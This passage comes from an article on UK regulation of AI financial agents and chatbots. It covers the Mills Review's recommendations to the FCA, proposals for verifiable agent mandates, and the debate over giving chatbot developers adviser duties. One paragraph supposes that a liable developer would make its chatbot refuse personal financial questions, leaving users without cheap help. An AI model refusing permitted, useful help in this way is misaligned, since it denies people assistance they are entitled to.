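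AI systems cannot be liable because they have no legal personality. That leaves the user, the agent's provider, the shop and the bank. Mills expects financial firms that cannot tell who would bear a loss to ask customers to confirm every step, which removes most of the reason for having an agent. Records of customers' instructions, such as those Visa keeps, can show what they asked for, but someone still has to decide who pays for a wrong purchase when the record is clear. A speech quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon names consent, disputes and liability for mistaken payments among the biggest unsettled issues for regulators.

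### The Mills Review and what followed

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, published his review on 6 July 2026. He found the existing rules broadly sound where AI supports human decisions, and under more strain as it begins to act. He made seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Review and adapt the regulatory perimeter.
2. Strengthen coordination with other authorities, in Britain and abroad.
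3. Monitor the move to autonomous AI and clarify how existing rules apply to it.
4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess the models that financial firms use.
5. Lay the foundations for AI agents in finance.
6. Use AI in the FCA's own supervision, with people still making the decisions.
7. Develop a free public-interest AI service for financial guidance.

Mills wanted the perimeter review within three to six months, so by early January 2027. It would examine how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and how the "by way of business" test applies. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave it where it is. Members of the House of Lords pressed the FCA on whether to regulate ChatGPT (Hughes (2026), in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*). In September the FCA was still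 considering a review (Hughes (2026), in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*).

He proposes a common framework for identifying AI agents and holding someone accountable for what they do. Britain has no register of companies that run AI agents, so a bank cannot reliably tell a genuine agent's instruction from an impostor's. Under the proposal, an agent would carry a mandate that a firm could check, showing who gave the authority, what it covers, its limits and how to cancel it. In the pension case, the mandate would have shown the provider whether the saver had allowed her agent to move a pension, but not that the new pension was worse.

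Mills prefers to build these standards into open finance, the FCA's programme for letting customers share their financial data between firms. He admits that AI agents may spread faster than open finance matures.

By October the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its existing work, according to EconoTimes. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the FCA would work on the agent framework with industry and AI developers, but gave no deadline. She also asked developers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers. In the experiments described earlier, warnings did little to protect people from bad advice. They may be more useful to developers, who can cite them in court.

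The FCA also published examples of good practice, which add no new requirements. On 30 October it published a joint statement with the regulators for competition, data protection and communications on how existing law applies to personal AI agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). The four regulators wrote to ministers in November. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open".

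A week later, Albu reports, the FCA said firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payments. It also warned that it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation, and it plans a policy workshop on agents. These steps clarify authorised firms' duties but give no new route to compensation for someone whose advice came from a general-purpose chatbot.

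### Should a chatbot count as an adviser?

The main argument for extending regulation is that it would give people who follow a chatbot's advice someone to complain to. In an FCA survey of 666 investors and would-be investors aged 18 to 40, 44% of the younger respondents already believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, according to EconoTimes. A duty to the customer would also give developers a financial reason to reduce errors and to refuse payments for steering people towards particular products.

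Authorised firms add that the present boundary is unfair to them. A bank giving personal recommendations has to meet the full rules, while a chatbot can offer something very similar without meeting them. PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers, wants the two to compete on equal terms (Investment International). Its members compete with chatbots, but customers also have an interest in equal terms, since the present rules may push them towards the adviser with the fewest obligations.

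The main argument against giving developers adviser-style duties is that people could lose cheap help. Few people in Britain use a traditional financial adviser, and a developer with those duties might make its chatbot refuse personal questions. Suppose 100 people follow a free chatbot's advice. Ninety gain £300 each and ten lose £1,500 each, so the group is £12,000 better off. A developer that had to cover every loss would owe £15,000, or £150 per user, and would collect none of the £27,000 in gains. It would do better to stop answering, and all 100 people would lose the help.

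Real liability would not cover every loss, because an adviser pays only for bad advice. A company could also recover some of the cost through subscriptions, but the people with least access to a human adviser are also the least likely to pay for a subscription. In a related argument, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, warned that premature rules on AI agents could slow down useful products (UK Finance (2025)).

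Much of the disagreement is about how developers would respond, and nobody has tested that. Britain's experience with human advice partly supports the critics. The FCA introduced targeted support because firms had been reluctant to help ordinary customers for fear of crossing into regulated advice. The free public service that Mills recommends would reduce the harm from refusals, if it were good enough for people to use.

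Regulators could also choose something between full adviser status and none. Mills points to the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. The Treasury could use it to ban paid steering in financial answers, or to stop a chatbot from recommending a product when an identical one costs less. Under either rule, a chatbot could still explain how pensions work and compare charges. The second rule would have covered the saver's transfer, but she would get her money back only if the government also let her complain to a body such as the ombudsman and made the developer pay any award.
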